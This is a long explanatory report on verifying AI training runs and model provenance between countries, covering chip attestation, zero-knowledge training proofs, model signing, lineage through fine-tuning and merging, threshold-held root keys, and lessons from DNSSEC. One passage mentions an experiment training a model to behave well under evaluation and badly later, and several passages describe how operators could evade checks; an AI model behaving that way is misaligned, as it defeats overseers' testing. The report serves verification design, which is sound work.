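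The main weakness for international use is that the signing software runs on the trainer's own machine, where obfuscated code protects it. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the software's behaviour, extract its code or alter it unnoticed. That is a strong assumption if the trainer is a government with months to study the program. Running the software in a trusted execution environment would make it harder to attack, but the verifier would then depend on the chip maker's root of trust again.

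### Where could a foreign government repeat the training?

Repeating a segment requires the weights, the data and the code, which may be among a company's most valuable secrets. The operator won't want to send them to a foreign government, and that government has little reason to trust a repeat done on the operator's own computers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that all the parties believe is secure enough not to leak what they bring into it. It could be fairly small because the verifier repeats only samples of the work. In the invented run, 1% of the work is 144,000 chip-hours, which would take a cluster of 1,000 similar chips six days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), also lists small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the things still to be built.

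Scher and Thiergart call this kind of infrastructure "a tall order", mainly because two rival governments would have to trust the same chips. China might suspect that US-made chips had a back door that copied its model weights, and the US would have the same worry about Chinese chips. Inspecting the chips would not resolve these suspicions. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya cites researchers who hid malicious changes in a chip by altering its chemical doping, which left the circuit layout unchanged and was nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. He also says that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

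Cankaya therefore wants to avoid shared chips altogether. His alternative is an audit room inside the operator's own data centre, which would work as follows:

1. Devices on the network hash the data passing through and send only the hashes to the foreign verifier.
2. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator brings the matching data into the audit room.
3. Each side repeats the work on its own computer and checks the result.
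4. If the two computers agree, a short, pre-agreed answer leaves the room.

Optical splitters copy the data to both computers, and one-way links stop information from flowing back. These parts contain no logic, so both sides should be able to inspect them.

Neither government has to trust the other's processors, which is a big advantage over a shared data centre. But the verifier's computer could leak one bit of information each time it deliberately gave a wrong answer, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to allow. They would also need a way to tell cheating from a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The design is a working draft, and its example covers one user request to a finished model. A training run would involve much more traffic between chips, which Cankaya says is harder and more expensive to monitor.

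He is also sceptical of schemes that depend on a single chain of trust. He thinks rival states are unlikely to believe that commercial chip makers can resist foreign governments, let alone their own. If he is right, a shared root would also need independent checks like these.

### Proving the calculation without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted place to repeat the work. It lets an operator convince a regulator that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret inputs, and checking it takes much less work than repeating the calculation. The proof also doesn't depend on a key inside a chip, so the regulator wouldn't have to trust the chip maker's root. But producing such a proof takes a very large amount of computation.

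*zkDL* (2023) describes its method as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. The method handled networks with tens of millions of parameters. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) followed with a system called Kaizen. Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step on VGG-11, an image-recognition network, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

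The largest model these training proofs have been used on has 13 billion parameters. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that a system called VeriLoRA proves one step of fine-tuning on such a model in about 250 seconds on an NVIDIA A100. VeriLoRA covers only LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. At that speed, a million steps would take one A100 about eight years. An operator could prove many steps in parallel, but pre-training updates every parameter, so proving each step would take far more computation.

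Liang and colleagues report a faster time of 131 seconds at 13 billion parameters, but for a different kind of proof. The operator first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses some test text, and the operator proves the model's score on it. This could help a regulator confirm a claim about a model's abilities, but it provides no evidence about how much computation the training used. An operator that had stolen the model could also pass the test. The timing comes from benchmarks of individual operations and covers only those they measured.

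*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes folding proofs of individual training steps into one certificate for the whole run, which would be convenient for a foreign regulator. The operator would still have to prove every step. It might also have to disclose its training method, since *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public part of the proof usually encodes it.

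Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a different design could reduce the overhead. Most existing systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. In the new design, the operator commits to hashes of the actual intermediate results at every step. When an auditor picks a step, the operator repeats it on ordinary GPUs and proves only that randomly chosen numbers are correct. If at least 1% of the numbers are wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The description of the model stays private.

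The design also includes a running total of computation:

total after step *t* = total after step *t* − 1 + operations in step *t*

The proof fails if this total exceeds a limit set before training. This would address part of the completeness problem, because the operator couldn't drop steps from the middle of the run without breaking the chain.

An operator could still invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. The design therefore needs independent evidence, preferably from a device that the auditor installs to record traffic between the machines. Relying on such a device brings back some of the difficulties with trusted hardware.

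Nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2–10% to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Most of the extra cost comes from making GPU arithmetic deterministic, which is necessary to repeat calculations exactly. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These are serious gaps because many leading developers now use these methods.

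They also identify proving backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust the weights, as their riskiest open problem. They say nobody has demonstrated it in zero knowledge for a model with even a million parameters. This is hard to reconcile with their descriptions of *zkDL* and VeriLoRA, unless they mean that nobody has done it with the floating-point arithmetic GPUs use.

### Letting the chip certify the job

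A cheaper option is for the hardware to certify what it ran, which Baker and colleagues discuss as a hardware-backed workload certificate. Security features such as confidential computing would make the chips log traces of their activity, and a verifier would analyse the logs without exposing the operator's secrets. This suits a shared root because the certificate would depend on the same keys as the chip's other attestations.

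An attestation of a training run would have to prove much more than NVIDIA's current attestation, which mainly covers firmware and drivers. A verifier would need to establish which program, model and data were on the chip, even if the operator had disguised them. For example, a program that appears only to serve users might also be training another model. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, even if the verifier can trust the system software.

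They think that on-chip methods could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the chips might come from suppliers that one side doesn't trust, and operators might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough. They expect that a determined state could get around the checks until there is substantial progress on these problems.

### Did anything else run?

A perfect record of one training run can't show whether a second run took place in the same building. To rule that out, the operator has to account for nearly all of the site's computing capacity. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this point about proposed secure processors that would monitor AI chips. If verified records covered all or nearly all of the significant work at a site, a regulator could infer that no large forbidden run had taken place there, but it would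 learn nothing about other sites. Finding undeclared chips takes different methods, such as inspections and intelligence.

Rerunning samples of all the computation at a site would expose a lot of unrelated work, including customers' private requests. A less intrusive approach is to show that the chips were not training a large model. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Those results came from settings where operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who try to disguise their training.

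Physical limits may be harder to evade. Groups of chips must exchange huge amounts of data to train a large model, but much less to answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still serve users but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes related protocols for checking that a data centre's work divides into separate compartments, which is true of serving users but not of frontier training. A developer that found a way to train with much less communication would weaken both approaches.

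Cankaya doubts that totals would be enough even if they were accurate. A treaty might ban certain uses of a model or require approval before its release, and the total number of operations would not show whether a developer had complied with either rule. The total matters much more for a law based on a compute threshold, such as the EU's.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| The run used this much computation | Signed chip statements, a separate list of the site's chips, and repeats of random segments | Hash trees and signatures are ready. Tamper-resistant operation counters need research. |
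| The run used this data | Hashes of each batch, linked to the weights and checked by repeating random updates | Liu and Sharma tested this on models with up to 2 billion parameters, with an attesting program that they assume the trainer can't forge. |
| The run did not use this data | A complete chain of updates, and access to the training data to search for the text | The same tests covered exact text. Paraphrases and very small additions could escape. |
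| No other large run took place | Records for nearly all of the site's chip-hours or limits on communication between chips, plus a search for undeclared sites | This is the least mature. Most methods are proposals, and workload classifiers lack systematic tests against deliberate evasion. |

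## How can a certificate follow a model after training?

A training-run record ends with a hash of the final weights. Anyone who later receives the model can hash it again and compare the two hashes, so a certificate can follow the file even after it changes hands several times. But the hash only identifies the file, so someone also has to sign the hash and link it to the record of the run.

A large model is usually a set of files. The model from the invented run has 230 billion parameters, so its weights would take up about 460 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it needs configuration files too. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format for signing such sets. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a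 manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

This shows who published the files and that nobody has changed them since. It gives little information about how the publisher made them. When the format came out, fields for the training data and hardware were only planned.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed statements, each containing the hash of the one before it. The statement about the weights points back to a statement about the training data, and later statements cover compressed copies, deployment and individual answers. The proposal is one person's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force; it expired in October 2026 and is not a standard. It identifies the training run only by a label and has no field for the amount of computation, so a regulator enforcing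 a compute threshold would want the weights statement to include a hash of the full training-run record.

Even then, a dishonest developer could sign a statement attaching one model's hash to another model's run. To prevent this, the hardware that did the training has to link the hash to the run.

### AICert: linking weights to a run in hardware

AICert is an early attempt at this by Mithril Security, a startup, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, present it as a proof of concept. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, the security component whose registers store measurements, and works as follows:

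1. **Start-up.** The machine loads a fixed software image that anyone can audit. The module records a hash of each layer, from the firmware to the program that will run the training.
2. **Inputs.** AICert downloads the base model and the other inputs, hashes them, and stores the hashes in register 14.
3. **Outputs.** After training, it hashes the new weights and stores the result in register 8.
4. **Quote.** The module signs the contents of its registers with a key that the cloud provider has verified.

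According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, the user's software automatically compares most registers with known values. But AICert can't supply known values for the dataset or model the user expects, so the user has to check registers 8, 14 and 15 by hand. A foreign regulator would therefore need trustworthy hashes of the dataset and model from outside AICert.

AICert also reports how much computation the training used. It takes this figure from the training software, a method Mithril Security considers more accurate than multiplying the chips' top speed by the training time. The start-up measurements show anyone relying on the figure which version of that software ran.

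The 2024 version covered only fine-tuning on rented Microsoft Azure machines with publicly available data, and no third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet say a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also say the project has yet to address poisoned models and datasets. The second statement seems right, because a matching hash shows only that the developer used the declared dataset, which could itself contain the backdoor.

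The module was also virtual, meaning the cloud provider supplied it as software, so a regulator in another country would have to trust Microsoft as well as the chip makers.

### CACTEE: certifying a property of a secret model

A regulator may want to know a property of a model, such as its score on a test, when the owner refuses to hand over the model. *CACTEE* (Akkus and Rimac, 2026) describes a system that certifies such properties of models, datasets and software. A small controller program runs in a protected area of an Intel processor, and a larger protected virtual machine performs the computation and can use an NVIDIA H100.

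When the controller starts, it creates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in its attestation. The owner checks this attestation, then uploads the secret model and a public program that measures the property. The virtual machine runs the program without network access, then sends hashes of the program, inputs and results to the controller, which signs them. The certificate contains the signature and the controller's attestation, so anyone can check it after both machines have shut down.

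This arrangement suits cross-border use because a regulator can read the measuring program without seeing the model. A certificate can also include earlier certificates for the inputs, so a model's certificate could contain one for its dataset. The system also records where the computation ran, using the cloud provider's statement and network delays to known locations. Akkus and Rimac admit that a malicious provider could route the traffic through another place, so a treaty shouldn't rely on the location record.

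Akkus and Rimac certified 12 examples. Testing SmolLM-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, on benchmark questions took about 65 minutes and 119 watt-hours and produced a 25-kilobyte certificate. Extracting metadata from a 6.5-gigabyte image dataset took under nine minutes, while counting licences and comment languages in a code dataset of similar size took almost three hours. These figures are totals for each job, and they don't report how long the same jobs take without protection, so the overhead is unknown.

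The examples show that the system can certify test results and facts about data, but none of them involves training a model. A certificate for a frontier training run would need much larger protected systems.

### Who may sign, and who decides?

Anyone can sign a model in OpenSSF's format using a company certificate, a self-signed certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to an online identity. The recipient decides whether to trust the signature. The example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking a signature to name the signer and identity provider they expect.

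The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) defends leaving trust policy to the recipient, arguing that this makes it easier to react when a supplier has been compromised. This flexibility has probably also helped adoption. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, says NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. But a regulator in Country B would still have to decide, without help from the format, which signers in Country A to accept.

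The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose standard attaches a signed history to images, video and other media, takes a more centralised approach. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, a camera or editing program must pass an evaluation before it receives the certificate it needs for signing, and that certificate must come from an authority on the C2PA trust list. The certificate also records how much scrutiny the product received.

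The C2PA's steering committee governs the programme and a task force administers it, according to Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). Any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets the published policy can join the list, according to a C2PA white paper (2025). SSL.com announced its admission in September 2025. The list takes the place of a single key above these authorities, and approved checking software has to consult it.

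When the programme launched in June 2025, companies vouched for their own compliance because the C2PA could not yet audit them. Slides published by LF Decentralized Trust (2025) listed the second quarter of 2026 as the target for independent checks, with a question mark after the date. An AI version of the programme that started the same way would give a foreign government little more than the developer's word.

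The C2PA is better at proving when somebody signed, which a regulator needs to know once a certificate has expired. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* describes a second list, for time-stamping authorities. The signer sends one of these authorities a hash and gets back a signed statement of the time. A checker can then confirm that the certificate was valid then, even if the issuer has since revoked it. Countries certifying AI models could copy this system almost unchanged.

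### A model that crosses two borders

Suppose the invented run took place in Country A, and A's national authority certified the operator. The operator signs the record and publishes the base model. A company in Country B fine-tunes it on 10 billion tokens of medical text. A company in Country C has fine-tuned the same base model on 20 billion tokens of legal text, and it now merges the two by averaging their weights. (Simple averaging usually works only for models that share an ancestor.)

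Every change to a model produces a new file with a new hash, so the original signature no longer matches. A certificate can follow it only if each company that changes the model signs a new record listing the hashes of the models it started from.

| Step | What links the new model to the old one | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in B | B's record names the base model as its starting weights | The medical data, the extra computation and any test results |
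| Merging in C | C's record names both parents and their proportions | Test results for the merged model, and the legal model's own record |
| Changing one weight | A signed record of the change, if anyone makes one | The identity of the file, since its hash no longer matches |
| Distillation | Only the developer's declaration | Everything |

Whether a statement about the base model also holds for its descendants depends on the statement's content. If A's record shows that the base model's training used at least 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, that remains part of every descendant's history. If the record shows that the training data excluded a certain text, the claim holds for the merged model only if B's and C's records show the same. A safety test of the base model doesn't carry over, because fine-tuning can change the behaviour that the test measured.

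The regulator in C also has to add up the computation correctly. B's fine-tuning used about 1.4 × 10²² operations and C's used about 2.8 × 10²², by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The merge needs about three operations per parameter, or 7 × 10¹¹ in total. Looking only at the last record would miss almost all of the computation, while adding the two parents' totals would count the base model twice and give 4.2 × 10²⁵. The correct total is about 2.1 × 10²⁵, and the regulator can detect the overlap from the shared hash of the base model.

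Merging is easier to check than training. Averaging two numbers doesn't have the rounding problem that makes training hard to repeat, so a verifier with both parents could redo the merge in the same format and expect the same hash. But B's company may refuse to share its weights. The C2PA has this problem with images made from other images, and says that without the original data, a checker can only confirm that somebody validated the source image earlier. A system like CACTEE could help by doing the merge in a protected environment and including both parents' certificates.

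A developer can easily hide a model's origin by changing one weight out of 230 billion, which would almost certainly leave the model's behaviour the same but completely change its hash. Certificates are therefore a poor way to track developers who would rather not have one. They work best under a rule that developers must present one, for instance before selling a model.

A test of the weights could help when a record is missing. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) proposes a way to check whether one model descends from another. A trusted authority has to examine both models, using a certified copy of the starting model and some sample data. The method worked about as well when the sample data only resembled the original fine-tuning data, which is useful because the authority may be unable to confirm what the original data was. However,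 the method tests a claimed relationship, so a regulator with an unknown model would first need to guess its parent.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. None of the old weights go into the new file, and the training data looks like ordinary text. Sharif reports that three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract a frontier model's capabilities through over 16 million exchanges. In his draft, the original provider would sign every answer, but the signature is sent separately from the text, so someone copying the answers could discard it and keep the text. A developer that distilled a model without permission has reason not to declare it, and could leave it out of a training-run record that is otherwise accurate.

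### Is the certified model safe, and is it the one in use?

Provenance shows where a model came from, but a model with perfect provenance can still be dangerous. Aguirre and Millet cite an Anthropic experiment that trained a model to behave well during evaluation and badly later. A complete and correct record of that training run would help an investigator who knew what to look for in the data, but someone would still have to test the model.

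Most users never receive a model's weights. They send requests to a company's server and see only the answers, so the company could have one model certified and then run another. To prevent this, the serving machine has to attest too. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) describes a certificate for each answer. An outsider would first check the machine's attestation in the usual way, then compare the hash of the model's weights with the one its developer published, and finally hash the answer and compare the result with the hash in the certificate.

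These checks would tie the answer to the certified weights if nothing changed after the machine took its measurements. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing systems attest only to a protected machine's starting configuration. An attacker who exploits a bug could later replace the weights or send requests to a cheaper model without changing the attestation.

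The EVOLVE system adds a monitor inside the protected machine. The monitor checks the program's attempts to write to memory outside its temporary working area, and records a violation if anything other than the requested model's code tries to change the answer. The machine then signs that record together with the input and output. Requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks. Doubling the time per request would be very expensive for a large language model, but these tests are too small to show whether the slowdown would be similar.

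A developer can also require attestation before the weights can be decrypted. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, released in September 2026, withholds the decryption key until the receiving machine proves that it meets agreed conditions. However, its public demonstration used synthetic evidence, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

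## How would a single shared root be built, and who would hold its key?

Nobody seems to have published a design for a shared root that certifies AI compute. Ansari reviews 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance, including chip registries, licences and off-switches, but none is a common certificate authority. Several proposals give keys to a group of states, but the states would mostly use them to approve what chips may do, not to certify evidence of past activity as a shared root would.

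### How far do existing proposals specify their keys?

The most detailed proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, the monitoring chip mentioned earlier. This processor would hold a private key for signing claims about the AI chip's work, and the enclosure would wipe the key if anyone tried to break in. The processor could also enforce rules, and the power to change them might belong to the chip's owner, a group of states, or somebody in between.

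Aarne and Petrie explain how states could share the power to change the rules in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The factory would put the public keys of a few major states or blocs, called approvers, into each guarantee processor during assembly. The processor would accept a rule change only if every approver had signed it. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, such as three months, but a majority of approvers could extend it if they couldn't all agree on new rules.

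An approver could cheat by signing stricter rules in public and secretly signing an extension of the old rules for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's private key in a guarantee processor too. The processor would number everything it signed and refuse to sign conflicting rules. They leave the details to further research. The holders of a shared root's key could cheat in a similar way, by secretly certifying a second authority for the same country.

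A simpler idea is to require several signatures before a large training run can start. Belfield suggests this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) as one feature chip-producing states could require under a "Secure Chips Agreement". Ansari rates the idea as speculative and says no prototype exists. Its supporters would still have to work out how to manage the keys, who can sign, what happens when a signatory doesn't respond, and how much delay signing would add.

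The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a whole treaty. In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, an executive council that starts with the US and China governs the agreement, and a technical body coordinates verification. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. (The invented run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations would be about 21 times over the limit.)

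The draft's overview of its main components lists no certificate authority, so the approvals could be ordinary documents. If the coalition signed them digitally, each would show that a run had permission to start, but a regulator would still need separate evidence of what the operator then ran. The draft also supports independent checks by the US and China, so neither would have to rely entirely on the technical body.

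### An invented hierarchy

The hierarchy below is a worked example. It takes its limits on names, purposes and depth from the internet's certificate standard.

Training runs and models usually fall under some country's law, so each state certifies its own operators and developers. Two shared authorities directly below the root certify chips and verifiers, because these serve many countries. This prevents Country A from accrediting a friendly laboratory on its own and expecting every other state to accept its reports.

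| Authority | Who certifies it | What it certifies | Limits in its certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's national authority | Shared root | A's run authority and model authority | Names in Country A; one more level of authorities |
| A's run authority | A's national authority | Data centre operators, which sign training-run records | Names in Country A; "training run" label; no more authorities |
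| A's model authority | A's national authority | Developers, which sign statements about a model's origin | Names in Country A; "model" label; no more authorities |
| Verifier authority | Shared root | Accredited verifiers, which sign attestation results | "Verifier" label; no more authorities |
| Chip authority | Shared root | Chip makers' roots | Four more levels of authorities |

If Country A's run authority signed a certificate for "Country B, Northern Data Centre", a regulator's software would reject it for breaking the limit on names. The software applies this limit to every certificate further down the chain, so Country A can't get around it by creating another authority.

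The limit on depth (the "path length" in the standard) stops Country A from placing another country's whole system under its own. A's national authority can certify a run authority, which can certify operators. If A certified Country C's national authority instead of a run authority, C's run authority would be one level too deep.

The labels keep the branches separate. If A's run authority certified a laboratory as a verifier, a regulator that required the "verifier" label would reject the laboratory's reports, because A's run authority has only the "training run" label.

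The chip branch needs more levels because chip makers already have their own chains. For an NVIDIA GPU, the chip authority would countersign NVIDIA's root, which heads the chain of five certificates described earlier. The key in each of the first four certificates signs the next certificate, so the chip authority has to allow four more levels. The certificates in existing chips presumably don't contain the new scheme's labels, so verifiers would have to be set to accept this branch only for checking chips.

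When the regulator in Country B receives a training-run record, it follows one chain from the root to the operator and another to the verifier. The verifier has already followed a third chain from the root through the chip authority to each chip. If the operator later publishes the model, a fourth chain leads from the root to the developer that signed the statement linking the model's hash to the run.

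None of these limits can show where a data centre is. Country A could certify a site in Country B under a name that placed it in Country A, and the name would pass every check. To catch this, the members would need a register of data centres and some way to inspect them.

The root would sign few certificates, because the authorities below it would do the everyday work. If 40 national authorities and the two common ones each needed a new certificate every two years, the root would sign 21 a year. Its holders could keep the private key in a safe, on equipment that never connects to a network, and take it out a few times a year.

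### Who should hold the root key?

The limits protect members from one another but not from the root, which sets them. Who controls the root's private key therefore matters to every member.

A single state could set up a root fastest. The US would be an obvious candidate, since the leading AI chip companies are already subject to its export rules. But the other members would have to trust that state not to forge certificates, and it could refuse to renew a rival's certificate during an unrelated dispute.

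Chip makers have the technical experience, because they already run roots of trust. However, they sell chips to the operators whose records would need checking, and their home governments can pressure them. They are also badly placed to decide which of two competing agencies is the legitimate authority in a foreign country.

An international body would have a better claim to be neutral, but Petrie and colleagues say it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust to verify and enforce rules on AI. That is one reason they want to build the trusted third party into the chip. A body that only certified keys would need less trust, but its offices and equipment would still be in some country, where the police could seize them.

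The last option is to divide the power to sign among several states. If there are *n* holders and *t* of them must take part in each signature, then:

holders needed to forge a certificate = *t*

holders needed to block a certificate = *n* − *t* + 1

If seven states hold the key with a threshold of five, any five acting together can certify anything, and any three can stop the root from signing. With a threshold of four, it takes four states to certify and four to block.

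| Signatures required | States that can forge | States that can block | Lost keys the system can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 of 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The first two numbers always add up to eight, so any protection against forgery makes blocking easier. (When Aarne and Petrie discuss voting on chip rules, they say that *n* − *t* votes are enough to block a change. That is one too few. If two of seven states refuse to sign, the other five can still meet a threshold of five.)

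The best threshold depends on how the key holders are likely to align. Suppose the US and two allies hold three keys, China and two partners hold three, and a neutral state holds the seventh. Under 4-of-7, either group can forge a certificate with the neutral state's help, so both will try hard to influence that state. Under 5-of-7, neither group can forge anything without at least one state from the other, but each can block everything. Rivals would probably prefer 5-of-7 for this reason. A two-member council like the one in the treaty draft would be even stricter if it needed both signatures, because neither member could forge a certificate alone and either could block one.

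Even if some members block a signature, existing certificates stay valid until they expire, so two-year certificates would give the members up to two years to settle the dispute. The members could also make renewal easier than admission, much as Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of approvers extend old rules. For example, the root might need five signatures to admit a new authority and four to renew an existing one. Four states could then renew a member's certificate over the objections of the other three, but they couldn't admit a new authority on their own.

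There are a few ways to make a root need several signatures:

- **A threshold signature.** Each state holds a share of one private key and computes part of the signature. The parts combine into one ordinary signature, so regulators' software needs no changes. But *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) points out that the firmware in standard hardware security modules, the protected devices in which organisations usually keep important keys, doesn't support these partial signatures.
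- **Several separate signatures.** Each state signs with its own key in a standard module, and the regulator's software counts them. The software has to know all seven public keys and the threshold, and ordinary certificate software expects only one signature.
- **One key with several locks.** A single module holds the root key and uses it only after enough states have signed the request. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* describes a version of this. The result is an ordinary signature, but everyone must trust the module that holds the key.

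States that suspect one another of tampering with chips would struggle to trust a single module. The second method seems safest for them because each state can choose and inspect its own equipment. It would require custom software, but only for regulators and verifiers.

### What does the internet's root key show?

The Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into numerical addresses, already has a root with worldwide reach. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can check that an answer is genuine. These checks start from one public key, called the trust anchor. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the matching private key. Its *Review of the 2018 DNSSEC KSK Rollover* (2019) explains that the system relies on all checking resolvers having the same trust anchor.

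ICANN rarely uses this key. According to *Root KSK Ceremonies* by IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the root, staff and representatives of the internet community usually meet four times a year for a signing ceremony. At a typical ceremony, they use the root key to sign a set of working keys, which then sign the DNS root's records for three months. They also replace old equipment and appoint new officers. A shared root for AI could keep a similar schedule.

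Seven people hold parts of a backup of the DNSSEC root key, according to PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN*. ICANN could use these parts to recover the key if it lost its own copies. In the 5-of-7 arrangement above, by contrast, each certificate needs the consent of several governments. DNSSEC is an example of one international body holding the key while outsiders attend to watch what it does.

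Replacing the root key has been slow. ICANN began using the first one in 2010 and planned to replace it in 2017. It delayed the change by a year because the measurements were "noisy", according to slides it presented in June 2026 to NOG.fi, a group of Finnish network operators. ICANN changed the key on 11 October 2018. Four days later, its *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and a few problems that operators had quickly fixed. The disruption was far below the level that ICANN and its community had agreed beforehand would justify going back to the old key.

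ICANN started preparing a second change in 2020, but the pandemic stopped the key holders from travelling. ICANN generated a new key in 2023, then abandoned it because the hardware modules were reaching the end of their life. IANA dates the replacement, KSK-2024, to April 2024. ICANN published this key in January 2025 and first used it to sign the root on 11 October 2026, two and a half years after generating it.

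Resolvers can learn about a new key automatically. The old key signs the new one, and a resolver must then see the new key for 30 days before trusting it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that an attacker would therefore have to keep control for more than a month to get resolvers to accept a false key. In July 2026, ICANN said that over 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted KSK-2024. Many resolvers don't report, so nobody knew exactly how many would fail.

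Few systems appear to have failed when ICANN changed the key for the DNS root zone. On 15 October, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* gives two examples. An administrator said that mail servers running an older version of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed names, and a user said that the firmware in an ASUS router contained only the old key. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

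An AI root's key should be easier to change than DNSSEC's in one respect, because perhaps a few hundred regulators and verifiers would need the update instead of millions of systems, and somebody could contact each one to confirm that it was ready. But a device that can't learn a new key, like the router, stops working properly when the old one is retired, so designers should avoid putting the root's public key anywhere they can't update it.

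The travel problem might be worse for AI. A war or a visa ban could keep key holders from attending a ceremony, just as a pandemic could. With a 5-of-7 threshold, the root would stop signing if three states couldn't send anyone. Holding ceremonies in more than one country, or letting each state sign at home, would reduce this risk.

DNSSEC is good evidence that one organisation can look after a root key for 16 years and replace it twice without serious disruption. It is much weaker evidence that rival governments would trust such an organisation to certify AI training runs. A false certificate might hide a military training run, which would be even more serious than a false DNS signature that could send people to the wrong website.

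### Quantum computers and keys that can't change

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a private key from its public key in the signature systems most organisations use today, including RSA and ECDSA. NIST has published standards for replacements that should resist such attacks, and makers of hardware security modules are adding support for them. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* notes that states signing separately with their own modules could adopt the new signatures without changing the rest of the arrangement.

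The DNS root isn't moving to quantum-resistant signatures yet. It now uses RSA, and ICANN plans to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029, according to Domain Brief. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarises 12 comments on the plan, ranging from broad support to technical concerns. Hackaday says the next major change will bring quantum-resistant signatures, but that doesn't match ICANN's plan, because ECDSA is also vulnerable to quantum attacks.

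A new AI root could use a quantum-resistant key from the start, because it would have no old software to support. Its holders could also sign each certificate twice, once with an established method and once with a newer one, in case researchers find a flaw in the newer method.

The keys inside chips are harder to deal with. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that replacing an obsolete cryptographic method built into hardware means replacing the hardware. An attacker with a quantum computer could calculate a chip's private key from the public key in its certificate and sign false statements in the chip's name. A quantum-resistant root wouldn't prevent this, because an attacker needs to break only the weakest signature in a chain of certificates.

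A firmware update might give an existing chip a new, quantum-resistant attestation key. But the chip's old identity key would normally certify the new one, so an attacker who had broken the old key could certify a new key too. The chipmaker would have to register the new keys while the old ones were still safe, probably with an inspector present at the most sensitive sites. Replacing the chips would avoid this problem but take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimate that if verification needs new chips with better security, developing them would take at least two years.

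Old records need protection as well. Someone in 2040 might be able to forge a chip's ECDSA signature on a record dated 2027. Operators should therefore get quantum-resistant time stamps for their training-run records now, even if the chips still use ECDSA, because a forger couldn't fake a time stamp from 2027.

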